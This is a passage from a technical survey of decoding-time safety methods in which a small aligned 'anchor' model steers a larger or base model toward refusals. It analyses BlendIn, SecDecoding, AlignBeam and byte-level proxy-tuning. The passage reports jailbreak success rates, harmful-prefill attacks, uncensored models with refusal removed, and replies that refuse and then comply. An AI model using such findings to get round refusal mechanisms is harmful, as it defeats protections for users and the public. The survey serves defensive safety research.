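The mixing weight $\alpha$ changes from token to token:

$$\alpha = \frac{\hat p_A}{\hat p_L + \hat p_A} + 0.1\,P_L(t_A)$$

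Here $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_L$ are the top probabilities of the anchor and the large model, and $t_A$ is the anchor's top token. The anchor gets more weight if its top probability is the higher of the two, plus a small bonus if $t_A$ is also plausible under the large model. The software caps $\alpha$ at 1 and picks the token with the highest blended probability.

Suppose the large model gives "Here" a probability of 0.35 and "I" 0.10, while the anchor gives "I" 0.90 and "Here" 0.02. Then $\alpha = 0.90/1.25 + 0.01 = 0.73$. The blend gives "I" 0.68 and "Here" 0.11, so the reply opens with "I", as it would under Nudging.

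The formula implies that BlendIn can reject the anchor's top token only if the anchor gives it a probability of about 0.63 or less, because the large model's top probability is below 0.4 whenever the blend applies. This may prevent some bad suggestions in maths, but an anchor that recognises a harmful request usually refuses with high confidence, and BlendIn will then choose the same token as Nudging. Like Nudging, it also doesn't use the anchor when the base model is confident in a token that complies with the request.

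The results fit that analysis. Gan and colleagues first tested 100 prompts per test set and then the full sets. These are the XSTest scores for three pairings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Anchor and target | Nudging, 100 prompts | BlendIn, 100 prompts | Nudging, full set | BlendIn, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
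| Llama-3.2-1B with Gemma-2-9B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 50% is the rise from 0.10 to 0.15, or five more prompts out of 100. That difference disappears on the full set, and the other two gains are well within the 0.06 margin of error.

The scores are hard to interpret. The same pairing scores 0.03 on a sample and 0.52 on the full set, a gap too large to be chance, so the two columns probably measure different things. On the 100 prompts, the small Llama and Gemma anchors scored 0.94 and 0.96 alone, while the large tuned models from the same families scored 0.15 and 0.14.

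The margins of error for the full set correspond to about 250 prompts, the number of safe prompts in XSTest. If Gan and colleagues used only those, a high score would mean that the model answered harmless questions, and the test would provide no evidence about whether it refuses harmful ones.

The study's other safety test, JustEval-Safe, does use harmful requests, with scores from 1 to 5. The link between frequent intervention and poor results was not statistically significant there. Vocabulary overlap didn't predict performance either (correlation −0.24, p = 0.53). Gan and colleagues tested BlendIn only on the three test sets where the intervention rate had predicted poor results, so it has no JustEval-Safe score.

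### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, which switches between two lists of candidate tokens, treats disagreement between the two models as a sign of danger. Wang and colleagues measure this disagreement with a match ratio. The small aligned model drafts three tokens at a time, and the two models combined accept or reject each one. The match ratio is the share of the last seven tokens that were accepted drafts.

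Normally, the software applies SafeDecoding's formula to the shared list of candidates with $\alpha$ at 0.3. If the match ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, it raises $\alpha$ to 0.8 and switches to the wider list. (The paper's pseudocode swaps these two cases by mistake.) The threshold drops by 0.1 after every seven tokens without a switch, since the models agree more as a reply goes on.

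Every reply starts in normal operation, and the earliest switch comes after the seventh token, which is late for a refusal. In the worked example, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives "Sure" a probability of 0.47 and "I" 0.36, so greedy decoding opens with "Sure". The anchor gains real control only at the eighth token, when it has to refuse partway through an answer. Most anchors would do this badly, but Wang and colleagues' anchor was trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

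Their main test measures that skill by starting each reply with part of a harmful answer and having another model judge whether the rest is harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after a 20-token harmful opening. "Retrained target" means they gave the large model itself the recovery training.

| Target | No defence | SafeDecoding | Retrained target | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
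|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.2 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4 | 30.6 | not tested | 5.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 | not tested | 1.5 | 5.9 |

A model with about 1 billion parameters therefore provided most of the benefit of retraining a model 7 to 13 times its size, and with Vicuna it did better than retraining. This is good evidence that an anchor can correct a reply after the opening if its own alignment is deep enough.

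The method barely increased over-refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrongly refused 20.0% of XSTest's safe prompts without a defence and 20.8% with the method, according to a judge model. SafeDecoding raised the figure to 28.4%, and retraining to 29.6%. Measured by string matching, the method's increase was somewhat larger, from 26.8% to 30.4%.

The anchor's drafts also serve for speculative decoding, so each token took 8% to 29% less time than with the target alone. The main drawback was in maths, where Llama-2-13B-Chat's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

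All four targets were chat models, and even Vicuna, the least safe, gave harmful answers to only 4% of plain AdvBench requests without any defence. A base model would be harder to steer, and its disagreement with the anchor might be a less reliable signal. The two can disagree on a harmless request simply because the base model rambles, and the small model would then step in unnecessarily. Differences in style already seem to matter for Vicuna. With their defence, three other jailbreak methods still succeeded against it 8% to 18% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% under SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect that Vicuna's conversational style differs too much from the anchor's.

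### SecDecoding

SecDecoding takes its danger signal entirely from two small models that share the target model's vocabulary. The second is a copy of the first, fine-tuned to refuse. Its training set paired 36 harmful prompts with refusals and 18 harmless prompts with the first model's own answers, which keep the two models nearly identical on ordinary requests.

At each token, the software adds up the differences between the pair's probabilities for a fixed set of safety tokens, such as those in "sorry", "cannot", "illegal" and "Sure". It skips tokens to which both models give very little probability. The total, $d_t$, sets the offset strength:

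$$w_t = 10\,\left(1 - e^{-10 d_t}\right)e^{-0.05(t-1)}$$

The update is then the proxy-tuning rule with a strength that varies by token:

$$\tilde z_t = z_L + w_t\,(z_A - z_S)$$

If the pair agrees completely, $w_t$ is 0 and the target continues unchanged. At the first token, a total difference of only 0.01 gives a $w_t$ of about 0.95, close to standard proxy-tuning, and a difference of 0.1 gives 6.3. The last factor reduces the maximum $w_t$ from 10 at the first token to about 3.9 at the twentieth and 0.9 at the fiftieth.

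This handles the case that Nudging misses, because the large model's confidence doesn't affect the trigger. In the worked example, the small models disagree strongly about "I" and "Sure", so the strength is almost exactly 10. The small pair's shift of 6.5 becomes 65, far more than the 7-point lead "Sure" has in the large model that strongly prefers to comply. But if the anchor wrongly treats a harmless request as harmful, the same multiplication makes its error almost impossible for the large model to override.

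Wang, Liu and colleagues tested seven jailbreak methods on each of four targets. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Target | Refusal training | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Intact | 68 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored version | Removed | 88 | 79 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uncensored version | Removed | 63 | 3 | 3 |
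| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, uncensored version | Removed | 90 | 71 | 12 |

The anchors had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, yet they restored refusals in 70B and 72B models. An eighth method, which uses jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, was harder to stop and still succeeded 28% to 44% of the time.

The three uncensored targets are closer to base models than any model that Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding tested, but they are not base models, because they still follow instructions and write coherent answers. They may be harder to steer than base models in one respect, since developers deliberately fine-tuned or edited them to stop refusing. SecDecoding's two small models differ only in safety training, so the offset between them contains refusals but none of the question-and-answer behaviour that an ordinary anchor supplies. On a raw base model, SecDecoding might therefore produce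 refusals for harmful requests and the usual rambling for harmless ones.

The scoring also favours SecDecoding. Wang, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the reply contained a refusal phrase, and they generated only 32 tokens of each reply. A reply that refused and then complied, as about one in eight did in SafeDecoding's tests, would count as a failed attack. This could well happen with SecDecoding too, because its offset fades over time.

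The tests on harmless requests measured general ability rather than over-refusal. Multiple-choice knowledge scores hardly changed. Truthfulness fell from 51.9% to 43.2% for the uncensored 8B Llama model and from 66.2% to 54.4% for the 70B one, but only from 57.5% to 56.8% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The two models in the Llama pair evidently differ on more than harmful requests.

Speculative decoding raised SecDecoding's speed from 0.68 to 1.51 times normal on the 72B Qwen model and from 0.32 to 1.00 times normal on the 70B Llama model. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the faster version as lossless, but their pseudocode adds the difference between the small models' probabilities instead of their logits. If the software does the same, the two versions sample from different distributions, and the safety results for one may not hold for the other.

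### Choosing what triggers the anchor

*SafeThinker* (2026) instead uses disagreement between the original model and a safety-tuned expert as the trigger. For requests that an earlier check has marked as uncertain, it compares the two models' next-token probabilities. It blends them while they are similar, but if the similarity falls below a threshold, it uses the expert's most likely token. Under this rule, the large model can't block a refusal, however much probability it gives another token. If the large model is a base model, though, the two would often disagree even on harmless requests, and the expert could end up writing much of the reply.

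*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) lists several more rules for switching between a base model and an aligned one. The choice can depend on either model's top probability, the base model's entropy (how widely its probability is spread), the ratio between the two models' values, or whether the next token is a content word or punctuation. When the base model is unsure, the uncertainty rules let it write the next token, whereas Nudging gives that token to the aligned model, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine which model should write it.

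For refusals, the anchor's own probabilities are probably the most useful signal. A simple rule would let the anchor step in whenever it gives high probability to a refusal opening, whatever the large model predicts. This requires running the anchor at every token where the rule applies, whereas Nudging runs it only when needed. The extra computation is small if the rule covers just the first few tokens, and an anchor with a fiftieth of the large model's parameters adds little even over a longer span. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a rule that always follows the anchor will also copy its over-refusals and miss every harmful request that the anchor fails to recognise.

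## 2025–2026: Combining models with different vocabularies

Most of the methods so far combine the models' scores token by token, so the models need the same vocabulary. The anchor therefore usually has to be a small model from the target's own family, and that family may not have a good one, as Fei and colleagues found with OLMo. Nudging avoids this limit by passing whole words between the models as text, but it doesn't combine their scores. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to combine the scores of models that split text into different tokens.

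### Why the scores don't line up

A model outputs its logits as a numbered list, and each vocabulary has its own numbering. Entry 500 might be "sorry" in one model and a fragment of code in another. The lists also differ in length, even between models from the same developer. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has 128,256. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) counts only 9,651 tokens that appear in both.

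Models from different developers sometimes match better. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) found that Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 85% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-70B's vocabulary, but only 32% of those in Mixtral-8x22B's. (The low counts may be partly an artefact, because vocabularies use different symbols for the space before a word, so the same text can look like two different tokens.)

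Matching tokens by their text instead of their ID doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the large model has a single token for "cannot", while the anchor and the small base model split it into "can" and "not". All three are given a harmful request and the first word of a reply, "I". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Model | Next token after "I" | Next token after "I can" |
|---|---|---|
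| Large base | "can" 0.60, "cannot" 0.10 | "not" almost 0 |
| Small base | "can" 0.70 | "not" 0.20 |
| Anchor | "can" 0.95 | "not" 0.99 |

The anchor continues with "cannot" 94% of the time. Proxy-tuning would multiply the large model's weight for "can" by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, and leave the weight for "cannot" unchanged because the small models have no "cannot" token. If the other tokens keep their weights, "can" rises from 60% to 67% and "cannot" falls from 10% to 8%. At the next step, proxy-tuning multiplies the weight for "not" by about five, but the large model gives "not" almost no probability after "can". The reply probably continues "I can help", so an adjustment meant to encourage refusal has made the large model more likely to comply.

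The near-zero entry is realistic. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text the same way, so a model with a token for "cannot" rarely or never sees the token "can" followed by "not" in training. Hayase, Liu and colleagues report in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because its training text had "world" as one token.

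### Turning token predictions into byte predictions

Hayase and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 possible values, and an English letter takes one byte. All models can therefore share the same 256 options. No retraining is needed, because the software can work out the byte probabilities from the token probabilities:

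1. It lists the token sequences that could produce the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of it.
2. It discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, such as "can" followed by "not" when "cannot" is a token.
3. It multiplies the token probabilities along each remaining sequence.
4. It groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

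If $s$ is the text so far and $C(s)$ is the set of sequences that remain after the second step, the probability of the next byte $b$ is

$$P(b \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{T \in C(sb)} P(T)}{\sum_{T \in C(s)} P(T)}$$

In the example, once the text reads "I can", the large model may have finished "can" or be partway through "cannot". The next letter is "n" only in the second case, so its probability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60), or 0.14. The anchor gives "n" 0.99 and the small base model gives it 0.20. Proxy-tuning multiplies the large model's 0.14 by 0.99/0.20 and its 0.86 for everything else by 0.01/0.80. After rescaling, "n" has a probability of over 0.98, and the reply continues "I cannot".

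The second step makes the method practical, because keeping every sequence for a passage of 100 characters would take about $2 \times 10^{30}$ token evaluations. Hayase and colleagues use the fact that, with the most common kind of tokenizer, a sequence is valid if each neighbouring pair of tokens is valid. The surviving sequences share nearly all their tokens and differ only near the end, so the method needs on average 0.72 more token evaluations than usual. It also barely changes the model's predictions. OLMo2-1B needed 0.87 bits per character to encode English text with the method and 0.85 with its ordinary tokens.

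Generating a whole reply this way is slower because the software has to combine the models' predictions at every byte, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters. The software works with the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo, but not with those of Llama 2 or Gemma.

The table gives the percentage scores from Hayase and colleagues' test of proxy-tuning across model families, in which a pair of OLMo2-1B models steered Llama-3.1-8B.

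| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B anchor | Steered Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests), wins | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (maths problems), correct | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge), correct | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On maths and knowledge, the steered model beat both the base model and the anchor by more than 20 points. The base model's MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to reason its way to an answer in the required form, which the anchor steered it to do. On open-ended requests, the steered model only tied with the anchor, although the paper describes it as consistently better. These results fit Mitchell and colleagues' finding that the pair of small models mostly determines how helpful the replies are, while the large model improves their accuracy.

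These results show that a logit difference can transfer between model families, but Hayase and colleagues did not test harmful requests. An anchor with only an eighth of the target's parameters almost completely changed how the target answered, so refusals might well transfer too.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the extra computation of working byte by byte. In *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) convert both models' predictions to the set of all the tokens that the two vocabularies share. Averaging models this way gave accuracy comparable to the byte-level version, with faster generation. The speedup should be largest for pairs such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, which share most of their tokens. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) lets each model keep its own tokens but requires all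 the models to generate the same text, and runs extra steps for any model that falls behind.

### How AlignBeam works

Chawla and colleagues published AlignBeam in June 2026. It translates the anchor's most likely tokens into the target model's vocabulary and needs no small base model. The anchor in nearly all of their experiments is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The translation, which they call a text bridge, works like this at each step:

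1. The software takes the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens.
2. It turns each one into text and cuts that text with the target's tokenizer.
3. If the result is a single target token, the software gives that token a score based on both models' probabilities.
4. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

For an anchor token $s$ that translates to the target token $d$, the score is

$$f[d] \mathrel{+}= \alpha\,P_A(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_L(d)$$

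$P_A$ and $P_L$ are the anchor's and the large model's probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the mixing weight, 0.5 by default. The symbol $\mathrel{+}=$ means the software adds the right-hand side to a running total that starts at zero. This is SafeDecoding's formula with $\alpha$ kept between 0 and 1, so no score can be negative.

A full reply takes three phases:

1. **Priming.** Both models read the request. The anchor gets it in chat format with a two-line safety prompt, and a base target gets it as a question followed by "A:". The software combines their predictions for the first token and starts three separate replies, one from each of the three highest-scoring tokens.
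2. **Mixed decoding.** It extends each reply to $N$ tokens, always adding the token with the highest combined score. The default mixing depth is six.
3. **Target continuation.** The target finishes all three replies alone. A judge, which is another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rates each one for harm from 1 to 5, and the software returns the one with the lowest rating.

In the conference abstract by Chawla and colleagues, the judge picks an opening before the target continues. The algorithm in the full paper finishes all three replies before the judge picks one, and the paper's breakdown of running time fits that order. The paper also sets a harm threshold of 2.5 for the judge, but this has no effect on the choice, because the software returns the lowest-rated reply even if none meets the threshold.

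If an opening contains a refusal phrase, the software also limits the target's continuation to $N + 20$ tokens. Chawla and colleagues added this limit because base models have had no training in what should follow a refusal and tend to make things up. The limit also leaves the model little room to refuse and then comply, so it may account for some of the method's safety.

### What the translation leaves out

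In AlignBeam, only the anchor's top 50 tokens can receive a score, so the anchor has more control than $\alpha$ suggests. Even if $\alpha$ is 0 and the anchor's probabilities have no weight, the target has to choose from those 50 tokens, and a compliant opening is excluded if the anchor ranks it below fiftieth. DExperts instead chose only from the large model's most probable tokens, so a refusal could be excluded if the large model gave it a low probability.

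The anchor can also get more than its nominal share of the combined score. Suppose the 50 tokens hold 95% of the anchor's probability but only 20% of the target's. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the anchor contributes 0.475 and the target 0.10, so after rescaling the anchor supplies 83% of the score. This may be common at the first token. After "A:", a base model predicts a word with a leading space, whereas a chat model starts its reply without one, and many vocabularies treat the two as different tokens. Unless the software corrects for this, much of the base model's probability falls outside the list.

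When the models come from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens have no single-token equivalent in the target's vocabulary. The software drops these tokens by default, so if the anchor had a token for "cannot" and the target did not, it would drop the refusal's most important word. One alternative keeps the first piece of the word, but this would add the anchor's probability for "cannot" to "can" and could repeat the error in the earlier example. Working with bytes avoids both problems.

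The better choice seems to depend on the models. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, keeping the first piece instead of dropping the token raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 80.6% to 93.8%. On a finance model built from Llama 3, the two versions gave identical results. The Llama 3 and Qwen vocabularies also overlap heavily, so AlignBeam's main results come from a fairly easy pair.

### Averaging compared with adding

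AlignBeam averages probabilities, while proxy-tuning adds logits. This difference matters most when the large model strongly favours complying. The table shows the probability of "I", the first word of the refusal, for three versions of the large model. It uses the earlier three-word example, in which the anchor's logits for "Sure", "I" and "other" are 0, 5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Large model's logits 3, 1, 2 | Large model's logits 8, 1, 2 | Large model's logits 12, 1, 2 |
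|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.09 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Proxy-tuning, $w = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Averaging, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the large model only mildly favours complying, proxy-tuning makes a refusal almost certain and averaging makes it slightly more likely than not. As the large model's preference grows, the refusal almost disappears under proxy-tuning but stays near 0.49 under averaging. The reason is that the average can't fall below the anchor's part of it:

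$$\alpha P_A + (1-\alpha) P_L \;\geq\; \alpha P_A$$

If the anchor gives "I" a probability of 0.98, then "I" gets a combined probability of at least 0.49, however low its probability under the large model. Adding logits does not guarantee such a minimum. In AlignBeam, the minimum applies to any token that remains after the translation, and rescaling normally only raises it.

The minimum can also favour the large model. In the second column, "Sure" has a probability of 0.50, so greedy decoding would narrowly choose it and the model would comply. At $\alpha = 0.5$, if the two models prefer different tokens, the more confident model usually determines the choice. This helps the anchor if the base model spreads its probability over many openings, as base models often do, but hurts it if the prompt makes one compliant opening nearly certain. In this example, though, raising $\alpha$ to 0.51 would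 be enough to change the outcome.

AlignBeam has another safeguard, because it starts three replies instead of one. A token misses the top three only if at least three others score as high, so its own score can't be more than 0.25. At $\alpha = 0.5$, any opening token to which the anchor gives a probability above 0.5 is therefore certain to start one of the three replies, as long as it has a single-token translation. A refusal can reach the judge even if its first token doesn't score highest, but the reply must also continue as a refusal through the next five tokens, at each of which the software keeps only the highest-scoring option.

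Averaging also keeps refusals that the small model learned before instruction tuning, because it subtracts nothing. But it brings in the small model's weaker knowledge too, which is a good reason to stop averaging after a few tokens.

Chan and colleagues treat averaging and multiplying probabilities as two members of one family of rules:

$$\left(\sum_k w_k\, p_k^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability from model $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the average, and letting $\tau$ approach 0 gives the product, which is the same as adding weighted log-probabilities. The product rules out an option if any model gives it zero probability, while the average rules it out only if all of them do.

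In their experiments on a range of text-generation tasks, multiplying the models' probabilities consistently worked better than averaging them. That result probably doesn't carry over to refusals. Agreement between two models is a useful sign when both are meant to do the same task, but an anchor is added because the base model would respond differently. Multiplying lets the base model block a refusal by giving it a low probability, which defeats the anchor's purpose.

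### Refusal rates on Llama base models

Chawla and colleagues tested AlignBeam on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B with the same 3B anchor and the default settings. The table gives string-match refusal rates as percentages.

| Test set | 8B alone | 8B with AlignBeam | 70B alone | 70B with AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 94.4 | 16.4 | 87.3 |
| HarmBench, standard | 15.0 | 79.6 | 9.6 | 71.9 |
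| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1 | 79.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9 | 61.4 | 9.8 | 58.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 13.3 | 19.7 | not reported | not reported |

These large gains are more direct evidence than the toxicity scores and GPT-4 ratings in earlier work, because both targets are raw base models and the tests count refusals of harmful requests. Ratings from a judge model confirm that most of the improvement is real. The share of AdvBench replies rated harmful fell from 47.5% to 1.7% for the 8B model and from 43.5% to 0.6% for the 70B model.

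The 70B model is about 23 times the size of the anchor. (The paper gives the figure as eight times, which is closer to the ratio between the two targets.) Its refusal rates with AlignBeam are 3 to 8 points below the 8B model's, a small loss for a large increase in size. The judge's figures for AdvBench show no loss, so some of the difference may come from unusually worded refusals.

The method raised the 8B model's refusal rate by only 6.4 points on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, and the judge still rated about 70% of the model's replies harmful.

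Byte-level proxy-tuning removed the need for a shared vocabulary a year before Chawla and colleagues wrote that existing methods for mixing logits require one. Their experiments don't include byte-level proxy-tuning, so it is unclear which method would produce more refusals when the two models come from different families. The table of averaging and adding suggests that the answer would depend on how strongly the base model favours complying.

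### Fine-tuned specialists

AlignBeam's developers also tested three fine-tuned specialist models, and the gains were similar to those for the Llama base models. On AdvBench, the refusal rate rose from 40.2% to 91.7% for a medical model, from 29.6% to 94.8% for a financial one, and from 11.2% to 80.6% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. On 900 harmful medical requests, the share of the medical model's replies that a judge rated safe rose from 77.3% to 96.8%.

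The maths model needed a mixing depth of 20 tokens. At six, it often opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. It had been trained to answer questions, so it was more likely than a base model to return to the task once mixing with the anchor stopped.

On WildJailbreak, the financial model's string-match refusal rate fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals that don't contain the phrases on their list. They also say the judge score rose, but their results show it fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. Different wording may explain the lower string-match rate, but there is no sign that the model became safer on these prompts.

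*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) objects to using a general-purpose anchor with a specialist at all. Nudging and BlendIn can intervene at any uncertain token, including technical terms that the specialist predicts better, so the anchor may override what the specialist learned. The paper proposes transferring safety through the models' internal representations instead. The objection applies less to AlignBeam, because the specialist generates everything after the first few tokens.

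An anchor can still make a specialist less safe through those few tokens. Chawla and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was fine-tuned on wealth-management conversations and kept most of its safety training. AlignBeam raised this model's judge score on Sorry-Bench from 75.7% to 85.0% but lowered it on WildJailbreak from 81.4% to 62.9%. The 3B anchor probably recognised fewer of the disguised requests than the target did, and averaging gave half the weight to the anchor's compliant openings.

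## What decides how much refusal carries over

With the same anchor and settings, AlignBeam made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 94% of the requests in AdvBench but only 20% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. How much refusal carries over could depend on how long the anchor takes part, how much weight it has, its training, instructions or size, or what the large model would have done without it. Chawla and colleagues varied most of these factors separately, usually with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the anchor. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from their experiments, but several of their explanations don't fit their results.

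### Mixing depth

The depth test held the mixing weight at 0.85 and varied the number of opening tokens for which the anchor was used. The table gives string-match refusal rates as percentages.

| Test set | Target alone | N = 0 | N = 3 | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 30.4 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| HarmBench, standard | 13.8 | 17.4 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
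| Sorry-Bench | 10.9 | 18.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |

Almost all of the gain comes by the third token. At N = 0, the target writes three replies alone and the judge picks one, though going by the published algorithm, the anchor still helps choose the first token of each. If so, that single token does little, which is plausible because both refusals and compliant replies can begin with "I".

Part of the jump at N = 3 may come from how refusals are counted. "I'm sorry" takes about three tokens, and "sorry" is on the list of refusal phrases, so any reply containing it counts as a refusal, whatever follows. In the main run, with six tokens of mixing, a judge model rated 98.3% of AdvBench replies harmless, so the rest of the reply was usually safe too. Chawla and colleagues give no judge scores for the other depths.

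Mixing can probably stop so early because the large model becomes more likely to refuse on its own once a reply has begun with "I cannot", as Qi and colleagues' test of supplied openings suggests. Chawla and colleagues also tried starting Llama's replies with "I cannot comply with that request because", without an anchor. The judge rated 99.0% of AdvBench replies and 91.6% of HarmBench's standard ones harmless, compared with 98.3% and 91.6% with AlignBeam. The anchor therefore did about as well as a fixed sentence on harmful requests, and it has the advantage that it can respond differently to harmless ones.

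SafeDecoding's benefit levels off at about the same point. On the chat model Vicuna, Xu and colleagues found little further improvement from using their expert model to help decode more than the first two tokens.

DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct needed 20 tokens because it goes back to favouring an answer, and its training included no examples of what should follow a refusal. A typical refusal sentence is about a dozen tokens long. At N = 6, the target takes over mid-sentence. At N = 20, the anchor can finish the sentence and produce an end token. AlignBeam treats a reply that ends during mixing as complete, so the target adds nothing. Ending the reply this way probably matters more than the extra depth itself. Chawla and colleagues report that 20 tokens greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They did not test a range of depths on this model, so 12 or 15 tokens might have worked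 as well. They also suggest ending a reply as soon as a refusal phrase appears, which would remove most of the need for a longer mix.

They also use depth to explain why AlignBeam barely helps on WildJailbreak, arguing that these long prompts spread the harmful content beyond the six mixed tokens. But those six tokens are part of the reply, and both models read the entire prompt before writing any of them. A likelier explanation, as with the wealth-management model, is that the 3B anchor doesn't recognise many of the disguised requests as harmful. When they mixed the same anchor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, the share of harmless replies on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. If the anchor tends to comply with these requests, mixing more tokens gives it more chances to do so.

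### Mixing weight

With the depth fixed at six, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 41.2% at a mixing weight of 0.10 to 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.50, then was 93.5% at 0.75. HarmBench's standard requests showed a similar pattern, with refusal rates of 28.1%, 59.9%, 80.2% and 80.8% at the same four weights.

Averaging has its own version of the log-odds condition, and it shows why the curve flattens at about 0.5. Let $R$ be a token that opens a refusal and $C$ one that opens a compliant answer. The refusal token scores higher if

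$$P_A(R) - P_A(C) \;>\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\left[P_L(C) - P_L(R)\right]$$

The left side is the anchor's lead for refusing, and the bracket is the large model's lead for complying. The fraction is 9 at a weight of 0.10, 3 at 0.25, 1 at 0.50 and a third at 0.75. A lead in probability can't exceed 1, so once the weight passes 0.5, an anchor that is nearly certain of a refusal word outweighs the large model at that token, however big the large model's lead, and extra weight makes no difference. Most of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as requests the anchor wouldn't refuse, tokens lost during translation, or refusals in unusual wording.

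An anchor that gives "I" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" 0.02 has a lead of 0.96. At a weight of 0.25, this overrides the large model only if the large model's lead for "Sure" is below 0.32. AlignBeam still got 81% refusals on AdvBench at this weight, so Llama's most likely compliant opening probably seldom leads by more than that, although starting three replies also helps refusals somewhat. This supports the idea that base models spread their probability over many possible openings.

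The anchor can have a high weight here because it only influences the first six tokens. When Wang and colleagues gave a 1.1B anchor a high weight for longer, it damaged the large model's maths.

### The anchor's safety training

If refusals come from the anchor's post-training, an anchor without it should provide few. Chawla and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with its base version and kept everything else the same. The table compares the string-match refusal rate from this run with the rates from three of their other runs. The N = 0 run used a mixing weight of 0.85, and the other steered runs used 0.5.

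| Test set | Target alone | N = 0, with judge | Base anchor | Tuned anchor | Tuned anchor, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 30.4 | 69.4 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| HarmBench, standard | 15.0 | 17.4 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9 | 18.6 | 35.2 | 61.4 | 63.6 |

Tuning the anchor added 25 to 28 points on these tests, and 40 points on HarmBench's contextual requests. But the base anchor had already added 52 points on AdvBench, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to beam search, their name for starting three replies and keeping the safest.

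Two of the other columns make it hard to believe that choosing among replies produces the 52-point gain. At N = 0 the software still starts three replies and the judge still chooses among them, yet refusals rise by only 13 points on AdvBench and two or three on HarmBench. Removing the judge, so that the software returns the highest-scoring reply, raises refusals slightly further on all three tests.

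The base anchor itself is the more likely source. Qwen base models often refuse blunt harmful requests. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench unaided, and a judge rated 79.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's AdvBench replies harmless. Chawla and colleagues don't report how the 3B base model behaves on its own, but it probably refuses more than the label "unaligned" suggests. AlignBeam's two-line safety prompt may also have increased its refusals, since a prompt alone made Pythia 12B refuse far more often in the test posted under *Base LLMs Refuse Too*.

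The experiment therefore seems to separate refusals the anchor learned in tuning from those it learned in pretraining. A cleaner version would use a base anchor that hardly ever refuses, such as a small Llama. The distinction matters when choosing a method because proxy-tuning would subtract the refusals learned in pretraining, and a Llama target has few of its own to replace them.

### The anchor's prompt and its way of refusing

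Chawla and colleagues tested the anchor's safety instruction directly on the 167 standard HarmBench requests.

| Anchor's prompt | String match | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 82.6 |
| Two lines | 80.2 | 91.6 |
| 45 lines | 66.5 | 91.6 |

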